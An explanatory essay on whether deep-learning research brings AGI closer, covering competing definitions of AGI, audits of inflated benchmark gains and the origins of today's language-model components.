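# Does deep-learning research bring artificial general intelligence closer?

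## What does it mean to say that deep-learning research does not advance AGI?

Deep learning is a way of building software by training a network made of many layers of simple units. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce a measured error. Developers use this method to build today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks a person can. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it with deep learning. Some researchers think that most deep-learning work does nothing to bring AGI closer. They think nobody understands the cognition an AGI would have to reproduce, so people searching for AGI cannot tell which steps lead toward it.

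Whether pessimists about deep learning are right depends a good deal on what they mean. "AGI" has competing definitions, research can bring a goal closer in more than one way, and the pessimistic view treats several independent claims as one.

### How deep learning works

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Before training, the weights are random and the network's output is useless.

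To train the network, a program feeds it an example, compares the output with the desired one and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the error. Calculus then yields a slope for every weight: how fast the error would grow if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way,

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope),

and the program repeats this with fresh examples, often millions of times. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and the measure of error. They do not write down how to solve the task, and afterwards they cannot simply read the solution off the weights.

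Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They split a vast body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so developers can train on a large share of the internet.

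Reinforcement learning usually follows. The system acts and receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded kind of action more probable. There is no right answer for it to imitate. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good learner notices after enough rounds that another guess pays better. For a language model, the reward may come from human ratings of its answers or from an automatic check that a program runs or a calculation is correct. After this training the weights normally stay fixed, so the model can use what is in the current conversation but does not store any of it in its weights.

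### Three definitions of AGI and what each counts as progress

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine. Informally, they took it to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment, in their sense, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, so a coin game qualifies and so does a job. Their formula is

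Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have equal weight. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most toward the score.

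Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played world-class chess, scores very low on this measure because chess is one environment with a small weight and the machine could do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would score higher. Anything that earns more reward over a wider range of situations counts as progress. The formula does not include the resources used to make the agent, so needing the whole internet for training does not lower a network's score. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because K is not computable. The formula also does not specify the score at which AGI begins, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score all that well, given how much of the brain serves the human senses.

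François Chollet, an AI researcher and software engineer, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure rises with the skill gained and the unfamiliarity of the tasks, and falls with the knowledge built into the system and the practice it has had. He discounts knowledge and practice because developers with unlimited data can train a system to be skilled at any given task, which hides how little it generalises. He classed the deep learning of the time as local generalisation, meaning that it could handle new inputs of a familiar kind. ARC Prize, which runs a competition on puzzles Chollet designed to test skill-acquisition efficiency, uses his measure to define AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans.

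Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start instead from tests that psychologists give to people. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Ten abilities carry 10 points each, and 100 points is AGI. The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, for years among its best-known critics. They scored two OpenAI models:

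| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Newer models have since overtaken both, but the table shows how much different research counts as progress toward AGI under this definition. Deep-learning models gained 30 points in about two years. A paper on packing more facts into a model could have added one point at most to GPT-5's score, whereas a working method of long-term storage could have added ten. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against trusting the total, because a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of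 amnesia. Developers already hide this gap by letting models take in enormous amounts of text at once, but that workaround becomes expensive to run and fails over days or weeks of accumulated work.

One weakness of the scoring is that different graders can arrive at different totals, as its designers accept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, adds that the ten abilities cover many domains but don't require a system to transfer its skills to unfamiliar conditions. That transfer is what Chollet wanted to measure.

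Whether a paper counts as progress toward AGI depends on which of these measures one uses. Suppose one paper shows that ten times as much training text yields a model that handles many more kinds of office work. That is progress by Legg and Hutter's measure, but it may not be by Chollet's, since the extra skill came from extra data. The effect on the ten-ability score depends on which abilities improved. Suppose another paper describes a network that learns an unfamiliar board game in an hour of play, where earlier networks needed the equivalent of centuries. That would be a large advance by Chollet's measure, but it might barely change the ten-ability score, because learning unstated rules from feedback is worth only one point in it.

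In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that the main divide is between systems that can do tasks and systems that can learn to do them. They reject all three definitions. They argue that no system with finite resources can perform well in every computable environment, and that a definition modelled on people is not general because people are specialists too. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replies that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody ever has enough of these. They would drop AGI as a target and instead measure how fast a system adapts to important new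 tasks.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the field should not have a single goal of this kind. They argue that AGI is too contested and that sharing the word gives a false impression of a shared aim. They cite reporting that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to recognise AGI once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a test far removed from psychology, and note that psychologists do not agree on what intelligence is. They also argue that vague goals lead to bad science, because a claim of progress towards an undefined target is hard to refute. They recommend many specific goals instead.

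If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right, "deep-learning research does not advance AGI" has no definite truth value until someone fixes the meaning of AGI, and neither does the claim that it does. It is fair to ask both sides for a definition, and once one is chosen, they can investigate the question. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out better accounts of AGI that avoid the problems they describe. Wang and Goertzel, who helped make AGI a research field, introduce a volume on its foundations by counting the precise definition of AGI among the things the field has to work out.

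### The split between narrow and general AI

The complaint that ordinary AI research neglects general intelligence is older than the success of deep learning. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023), several researchers had separately concluded by 2001 that the field had abandoned its original goal of building a thinking machine and was instead solving one kind of problem at a time. They planned a book, and in 2002 Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss chose "artificial general intelligence" for its title. Mark Gubrud had given an early definition of the term in 1997. In the preface to the published book, *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) distinguished work explicitly aimed at engineering general intelligence from "run-of-the-mill" AI. They called the latter "narrow AI", a label Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up from the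 futurist Ray Kurzweil.

In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel argued that solving narrow subproblems one by one would add up to general intelligence only to a limited extent, contrary to what most researchers assumed. Their reason was that the best way to build one aspect of mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. At the time, they could point to programs that played chess well but to none that was good at mathematical reasoning in general. They also acknowledged that none of the approaches in the book had been "terribly successful", that researchers' hunches about their own projects were a poor guide, and that AGI might one day come from methods unrelated to any in the volume.

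Voss and Jovanović renewed the complaint in the era of large language models. Their test is whether a piece of work is an identified step in an overall, detailed plan to achieve AGI. They write that very little AI research passes, and that research on generative AI does not. The test is strange because it depends on researchers' plans, while the dispute is about the effects of their research. A technique can turn out to be essential to a plan that nobody had drawn up when the technique was published. Voss runs a company, Aigo.ai, and the paper promotes a rival approach that he and Jovanović have developed.

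Later scores support some of their more specific complaints better than others. They held that language models "fundamentally lack robust reasoning", but two years later Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 seven points out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, up from zero for GPT-4. They also held that such models lack lifelong learning, which is consistent with the zero that both models scored on it.

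A short 2019 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, shows the same disagreement. Under a post titled *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, one commenter gave the machine-learning community of the time less than a 10% chance of ever producing AGI. The commenter thought AGI would need networks with feedback and memory that learn as they run, and saw the field making small improvements to networks that learn once and then stay fixed. A reader with more than five years in machine learning replied that this picture was inaccurate. Nobody had solved continual learning, the ability to learn new things during use without losing old skills, but a fair number of people were working on it, and such work went back to the 1990s. The commenter's estimate also rested in part on a belief that generality requires consciousness, which many researchers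 would not accept. The commenter still expected something like neural networks to play a part in AGI, and some current research to matter.

### How research can bring AGI closer

The most obvious way for research to advance AGI is to supply a component, even unintentionally. Hendrycks and colleagues speculate that a model might gain long-term memory from a small add-on that keeps adjusting the weights to take in new experience. Their example is LoRA, a technique introduced in 2021 for adapting a large model to a particular task with little compute. Whether LoRA would work as a memory is an open question. But a reader in 2021 who looked only at the paper's stated purpose would have had no reason to count it as progress towards AGI.

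Failed research can also help if it shows that an approach is a dead end. This works only when other people hear of the failure and draw the right conclusion, which doesn't always happen. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s tried to build an integrated intelligent system and fell short. Most researchers concluded that such ambitious projects were a mistake. Pennachin and Goertzel think this was the wrong lesson, and that the project needed a better theory.

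Deep learning can also contribute indirectly, because a commercially useful model attracts investment, which pays for chips and data centres that any later approach can use. Hardware can also influence which ideas succeed. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the argument that deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because chips suited to parallel calculation had become widely available. But a boom might also delay AGI by drawing talent away from the approach that would work. Voss and Jovanović complain that the success of statistical methods has filled the field with people who cannot see the problem from a cognitive point of view.

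Finally, deep learning can produce tools that do research. The most extreme case is what Hendrycks and colleagues call Recursive AI, a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. They treat it as distinct from AGI and allow that it could arrive before or after AGI. A system with much worse vision or memory than a person might still program and experiment well enough to find the ideas still missing for AGI. Voss and Jovanović themselves expect well-checked output from language models to be extremely valuable in training the AGIs they hope to build.

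### Four separate claims

The *contribution claim* is that most deep-learning papers add nothing to progress towards AGI. It could be true even if the field has the right approach and understands what it is building. A few dozen papers might produce all the progress needed to reach AGI, while the rest report small gains that nobody reuses.

The *direction claim* is that deep learning as a whole is not on a route to AGI, however good its papers are. The 2019 commenter held something close to it. Most papers could still be helpful if the claim were true, because they might indirectly help a different approach by paying for hardware or producing research tools. The claim also does not depend on ignorance about cognition. A well-tested theory of cognition would be an excellent basis for it, since such a theory might show precisely what trained networks lack.

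The *ignorance claim* is that the field does not understand the cognition it is trying to reproduce. This could be true whether or not the field is succeeding. Researchers with no theory of how people reason can still observe that this year's model solves problems last year's could not, and the method that produced the improvement may lead to AGI.

The *blind-search argument* starts from the ignorance claim and concludes that researchers cannot tell which steps lead towards AGI. It compares research to a blind walk through a maze. The comparison has no known author and circulates as an argument in its own right, though Pennachin and Goertzel come close to it when they blame the failure of the Fifth Generation project on its "lack of an underlying theory of mind". The conclusion could be true even if the ignorance claim were false, because knowing how a brain works need not tell an engineer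 what to build next. It could also be true even if deep learning is heading straight for AGI and most of its papers help, because researchers can make progress without being able to tell that they are making it.

That makes it awkward to hold all four together. If nobody can tell which steps lead to AGI, nobody can know that the steps taken in deep learning do not, since knowing that would require some idea of which steps do. Even if the blind-search argument succeeds, then, it supports only uncertainty about the direction claim.

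### Why people ask

Many people who fear that AGI could be catastrophic work in machine learning or could, and they want to know whether taking an ordinary job there would speed AGI up. The 2019 LessWrong post describes a rough consensus that safety-minded researchers need not worry much about this. Its author thought the best reason was that someone else will probably do the same work within about six months. The author had backed away from ambitious projects because of this worry, and each time saw others carry them out soon afterwards. Still, the author suspected that the consensus was partly due to motivated reasoning, because people wanted to continue their research.

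The argument from replacement is easy to confuse with the contribution claim. According to the argument from replacement, the work advances AI, but one person's absence would not delay progress much. The contribution claim would be more comforting if true, because most of the work would then make no difference, whoever did it.

Others doubt that yes or no is the right kind of answer. *dual useness is a ratio*, another LessWrong post, recommends comparing how much a piece of work shortens the time to AGI with how much it raises the chance that AGI goes well. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human ratings as the reward and which the post treats as both a safety technique and a way to make models more capable. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that anyone who advances AI capabilities for the sake of safety needs stronger arguments,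 because the effects lie in the future and are easy to overlook.

The direction claim alone is less reassuring than one might expect. An engineer who makes training cheaper at a company whose own models will never amount to AGI may still help pay for the chips, or build the research assistant, that someone else uses to develop AGI.

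## How much do most deep-learning papers add?

Few deep-learning papers are about general intelligence. Many apply known methods to one problem, such as reading medical scans or recommending films. Others reduce the computing resources needed to run models, prove something about how training behaves, or release a dataset. Many others propose a new method and report that it beats older ones on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

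A paper that proposes an improvement can be judged by whether it delivers one. This is a better test of its contribution than its subject matter, because a paper can bring AGI closer without being about it. If most new methods are no better than the old ones, most of these papers add little even to deep learning. Several groups have checked by re-running published methods under equal conditions, and many of the reported gains disappeared.

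### How a paper can report a gain that isn't there

To show that a method works, researchers compare it with a baseline, usually an older method or the same model without the new component. Every training run depends on settings that people choose, such as the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent). Researchers have a strong incentive to find good settings for their own method. If they copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper, the comparison partly measures how much effort went into tuning each method.

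*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) describes a near miss of this kind. An earlier version of the experiments showed gains of 41 percentage points on three audio datasets, but the gains vanished once the comparison included a well-tuned version of XGBoost, a standard method that uses decision trees instead of a neural network. Other groups publish without catching the problem. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collects results for models that work on networks of linked items, and compares the scores that papers gave for older methods with the best published scores for the same methods. In 38.5% of cases, the better score closed at least half the gap between the older method and the best result on record.

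Chance can also produce a gain. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In training, the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. When a language model answers a question, the seed determines which of the probable tokens the model picks. The same model therefore gets different scores with different seeds, and on a small test the differences are large. Many papers on mathematical reasoning use AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran one small model on this test with ten seeds. The model's scores averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

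Suppose a group modifies this model in a way that makes no difference, runs it with five seeds, and gets 7, 8, 8, 9 and 11 questions right. The average is 8.6 out of 30, or 28.7%, the same as before. But if the group reports only its best run, it will report 36.7%, a gain of eight points from a method that does nothing. This set of runs isn't unusually lucky. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 5.6 points. With ten runs it is 7.4 points. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a group that tries ten versions of an idea once each and writes up the best one has also picked the best of ten seeds.

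A larger test would expose the error, because the standard deviation of the same model's score was only 0.3 points on a set of 500 mathematics questions. But more questions do not remove every source of error. Hochlehnert and colleagues changed one model's AIME score by up to eight points just by running it on different computers.

Researchers also choose which competing methods and datasets to include in their comparisons. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) covers methods for choosing which variables a model should use. It found that new methods generally won more often in papers that tested them on fewer datasets and against fewer competing methods. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews a family of techniques for training on data in which one category is rare. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that their method was the best overall. The exception was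 the only study that had registered its protocol in advance. When later studies included one of these 68 methods, they always ranked it below their own. Neither review is specifically about deep learning, but deep-learning researchers have much the same incentives when they choose comparisons.

### The first audits

*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined neural networks for recommending products, films and the like. The researchers managed to reproduce seven published methods, and simpler techniques could often beat six of them. A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), compared 12 reproducible methods from prestigious conferences with a consistent set of simple baselines, one of which bases its recommendations on the most similar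 users or items. Simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12, and no neural method was consistently better than existing learning techniques. All 12 papers had appeared between 2015 and 2018, when deep learning was taking over the field and nearly every paper claimed substantial progress.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found something similar in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but under equal conditions the improvement over the years was marginal.

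Recommending films and matching images are a long way from AGI, so a pessimist who relied on them could be accused of picking weak fields. The transformer is a better test, because it is the standard architecture for language models. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reimplemented about 50 variants of it in one codebase. The standard version had 223 million weights, and the study kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation roughly equal across variants where possible. It used the same training settings throughout and tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most of the modifications made no meaningful difference.

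This result could be misleading if the modifications needed different settings or if Narang and colleagues built them incorrectly. To check the first possibility, they tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its original result, and the best still had a higher error than the unmodified transformer (2.265 against 2.182). To check the second, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. All six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

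The modifications that did help were mostly minor changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that researchers had invented in the same codebase. Methods in the last group might have done well because their inventors had developed them to suit that code. This concern has turned out to be unfounded for the two most useful minor changes, SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, which are now standard in language models from several companies. SwiGLU replaces the simple function inside the network's units, and RMS normalisation keeps the numbers that pass between layers at a stable size with less computation.

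### Reasoning and optimizers

Language models have changed a great deal since these audits, and two studies from 2025 looked at newer work. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested 23 models that research groups had trained to reason better about mathematics, 17 with reinforcement learning and six by imitating worked solutions. They ran every model on the same software and hardware, and used ten seeds for the smallest tests. Nine of the models started from the small model that averaged 28.7%, which had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The table gives average percentages and standard deviations for that baseline and four of the nine. AIME 2025 is the following year's set of 30 questions.

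| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for Open-RS1, despite reported gains of 10 to 15%. FastCuRL improved more on the older questions than on the newer ones, which suggests that its developers had fitted it to the older test. Only DeepScaleR had robust gains across benchmarks. Its gain of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 is close to the eight points the useless method gained in the worked example, so a reader who saw only one score for each could not tell which method worked.

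Reinforcement learning did improve models that had not been trained to follow instructions or imitate a stronger reasoner, although usually by less than ordinary instruction training did. All six models trained on worked solutions beat their starting point on most tests, and one rose from 12.3% to 48.3% on AIME 2024. The study covers only small open models, and it does not show that reinforcement learning fails to teach reasoning, since DeepSeek used it to train the large model whose solutions the baseline had imitated.

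*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined claims that new optimizers speed up training, which would make large models cheaper to train. An optimizer is the rule that turns the slopes into changes in the weights. Most developers use AdamW, and papers on alternatives typically claimed to make training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. A speedup of 2 means reaching the same error with half the training text.

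Wen and colleagues compared ten other optimizers with AdamW on models of up to 1.2 billion weights. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the error, and repeated this until no change helped. This took too much compute for the largest models, so they predicted good settings for those from the smaller ones. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion weights, the best were about 1.1 times as fast, and the resulting models were no better on standard tests. Much of the advantage claimed for the alternatives had come from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

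Researchers disagree about whether the advantage shrinks as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the best alternatives stay about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW up to 1.4 billion weights, if researchers adjust the settings correctly for each model size. The Chinese company Moonshot had also used a variant of Muon, one of these optimizers, to train its large model Kimi K2. If their critics are right, Wen and colleagues compared methods with unequally tuned settings, the same mistake they had found in other papers. Either way, the gain is smaller than many papers claimed but still useful. Initial training accounted for more than 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, another large Chinese model, and even a speedup of 1.1 times cuts the text needed for that stage by about 9%.

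### Audits from 2026

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the transformer audit with newer modifications and larger models. They trained a standard 1.2-billion-weight model and 19 modified versions of it on the same text with the same settings, then measured each model's average accuracy on 12 language tests. They trained the standard model three times with different random seeds to estimate how much of any difference could be due to chance.

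By the usual statistical threshold, six modifications helped, six did harm and seven made no clear difference. But if none of the 19 had any effect and each had a 5% chance of appearing to have one, the chance of at least one false result would be about 62%. After Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold to allow for this, only two improvements remained. The larger was 0.9 percentage points. When they tried the other modification in a model with three billion weights, training broke down with all three random seeds.

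These figures probably make the modifications look worse than they are. A strict threshold excludes flukes but also misses small real gains. Seven of the modifications that had beaten the standard model at the smaller size beat it again at three billion weights, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. One of the seven, whose gain at the smaller size had been indistinguishable from chance, scored highest at the larger size. Zhao and colleagues ran the larger standard model only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look better than they are, but it would have had to be much unluckier than any of the three smaller runs. They also gave each modification the same settings, and two of those that did badly had helped in much larger models, according to their inventors.

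Applications of deep learning, like new architectures, often add little. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) used language models to build simple predictors for 36 tasks on which studies in major scientific journals had reported deep-learning results. The simple predictor equalled or beat the published method on 12 of the tasks. On a scale where 0 is a trivial guess and 100 is the published method, the simple predictors' median score was 95.5. Their average was lower, at 85.7, because deep learning had a large advantage on some tasks.

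These numbers are not a failure rate for deep learning as a whole, because auditors tend to choose areas where they suspect a problem. Zhao and colleagues warn that their own selection is neither random nor complete. The audits also cover only papers that claim better performance, which leaves out most work on theory and datasets. But they cover several areas over seven years, and in most of those areas typical gains were much smaller than the papers had claimed. So the contribution claim is at least roughly right for papers that propose new methods.

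### More papers than moderators can handle

The number of papers has meanwhile grown very fast. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science usually post their work first on arXiv, a free online archive where volunteer moderators check submissions but do not review them in depth. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. Avasthi (2026), who writes about open science, notes that submissions to the archive's AI category grew more than sixfold over those last two years.

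Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools that speed up some parts of research. On 1 October 2026 the archive temporarily limited each person to two submissions a month, with at most three under consideration at once, while it improves its procedures. Rejected papers count toward the limit. Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, quotes the archive's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about researchers who slice one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small share of authors for a large number of low-quality papers. The limit did not reduce total submissions at first, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October.

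Avasthi objects that the limit makes the amount of science on record depend on how many hours moderators have, when AI tools let a researcher go from a question to a result in days. Some of the extra papers are presumably good. But a larger literature is harder to audit, and a full comparison takes a lot of computing time. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, each of the larger models took about three days to train on two machines with eight AI chips each. A group can publish an unreliable gain using a small fraction of that computing time.

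### Why a low success rate need not mean slow progress

In every science, a small share of papers has most of the influence, and many are soon forgotten. If most deep-learning papers add little, much the same is probably true of chemistry papers, and nobody concludes that chemistry has stopped advancing. The pace of progress depends on how many good ideas appear and how much each one helps. The share of papers with good ideas can fall while the number of good ideas rises, which may be happening now that submissions are growing so fast.

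The good ideas also accumulate. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation were among the few changes that worked in 2021, and by 2026 both were part of the standard model that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline, so a new modification had to improve on a model that already included them. This fits with evidence that a few innovations account for most of the efficiency gained in language models.

Defenders of the field can also point out that the work trains people and that a failed idea may rule something out. The training benefit is hard to measure but plausible, since an unsuccessful experiment takes many of the same skills as a successful one. But a paper that reports a false gain rules nothing out, and it may send other people in the wrong direction until someone checks it. For example, Zhao and colleagues found that one change to how a transformer weighs earlier words against each other lowered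 accuracy by 16 percentage points, although it raised the model's prediction error by only 2.4%. That is useful to know, but it took an audit to establish it at this size.

A paper's data or theory can also be useful to other researchers, whatever score the paper reports. Narang and colleagues trained their models on C4, a cleaned collection of web text that several of them had helped create for an earlier paper. Four years later, Wen and colleagues still used C4 to measure prediction error. The reply to Wen and colleagues relied on theory about how training settings should change as a network gets wider. Without that theory, researchers who tried the new optimizers on larger models could easily have concluded that the optimizers hardly helped.

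## Which research produced today's general-purpose models?

If few papers deliver the gains they report, the past decade's progress must come from the exceptions. One way to find them is to trace the components of a current language model to their origins. Companies keep the details of their newest models secret, but there are published accounts of all the main components, the oldest from 1986.

### Taking a language model apart

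The newest component is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which rewards a model when its program or calculation passes an automatic check. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model o1 in 2024 but kept the details private. DeepSeek described its own version in a January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, it trained a model using automatic checks and no worked solutions, and the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek aimed to improve reasoning in a general-purpose model, but it had first developed the algorithm for a mathematics model, by simplifying a method that OpenAI researchers had tested in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari video games.

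Chatbots also learn from human ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems on goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, partly for safety. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips. In 2022 OpenAI applied the same idea to written answers to train GPT-3 to follow instructions.

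Both kinds of reinforcement learning start from a model that already predicts text well. OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers' many techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Engineers had used text predictors for decades to help speech recognisers and translation programs choose the more likely of two sentences. In 2018, OpenAI trained its first GPT to predict the text of several thousand books, hoping it would then need few labelled examples to learn ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

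GPT is a transformer, and the transformer came from machine translation. In the early 2010s, a neural translation program used one network to read a sentence word by word and encode it as a fixed-length list of numbers. A second network wrote the translation from that list. Long sentences did not fit well, so their translations were worse. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio gave the second network access to the whole original sentence through a method called attention. For each word it writes, the network gives every original word a weight based on its estimated relevance, then works from the weighted average.

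Their program still processed text word by word, which is slow on chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, removed this step-by-step processing and kept the attention mechanism. Their transformer processes all the words of a training passage at the same time. The larger version was trained to translate in three and a half days on eight chips, and it beat earlier systems that had needed much more computation to train.

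A transformer has many layers, and training so many would fail without residual connections, which came from image recognition. He, Zhang, Ren and Sun, at Microsoft, noticed in 2015 that a network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. This was odd, because the extra layers could in principle pass their input along unchanged. Their remedy was to add the input of each small group of layers to its output:

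output = input + f(input).

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" (2015) proposed adding the input of each group of layers to its output, so that a group computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). If a group isn't useful, it only has to learn to make f zero. With this change, the researchers trained a network of 152 layers, which won that year's main image-recognition contest.

Kingma and Ba published Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, in 2014 as a general way to make gradient descent work when the slopes are noisy or vary greatly between weights. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's slope and another of the slope's square, and uses both to give each weight its own step size. They tested it on handwritten digits, film reviews and small photographs.

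All of this depends on backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the slopes. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks without intermediate layers could perform only very basic functions, and nobody yet knew how to train deeper ones. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train them. In their tiny demonstrations, one network learned to recognise whether a row of inputs was symmetrical, and another answered questions about two family trees. According to MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), the method needed another 26 years of growth in computing power before it beat its rivals at recognising images.

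### Could anyone have picked them out?

Attention and the transformer came from work on translating sentences, and residual connections came from work on labelling photographs. Backpropagation and Adam are general tools for training networks. The first GPT and both kinds of reinforcement learning came from OpenAI, DeepMind and DeepSeek, which say they are trying to build AGI. So research aimed at general systems did matter, but it relied on methods that other people had developed for narrow tasks. Voss and Jovanović's test, whether a piece of work is a step in a detailed plan for AGI, would have excluded the transformer.

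This history starts from the successes, so it makes narrow research look more productive than it is. Thousands of other papers on translation and image recognition appeared in the same years, and most contributed nothing that today's models use. The successes show that a narrow paper can supply a component of a general system, but not how likely a given paper is to do so.

People quickly recognised the value of some of these ideas, though rarely for their eventual use. Vaswani and colleagues said they planned to try the transformer on images, audio and video, and OpenAI built GPT on it within about a year. Backpropagation took much longer to gain recognition. Hinton was one of the few who kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given them up, and he was right. But in 2017, MIT Technology Review reported that his next big idea was to organise networks into "capsules", which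 the main language models do not use. He also complained that year that "most conferences consist of making minor variations", which is close to the contribution claim.

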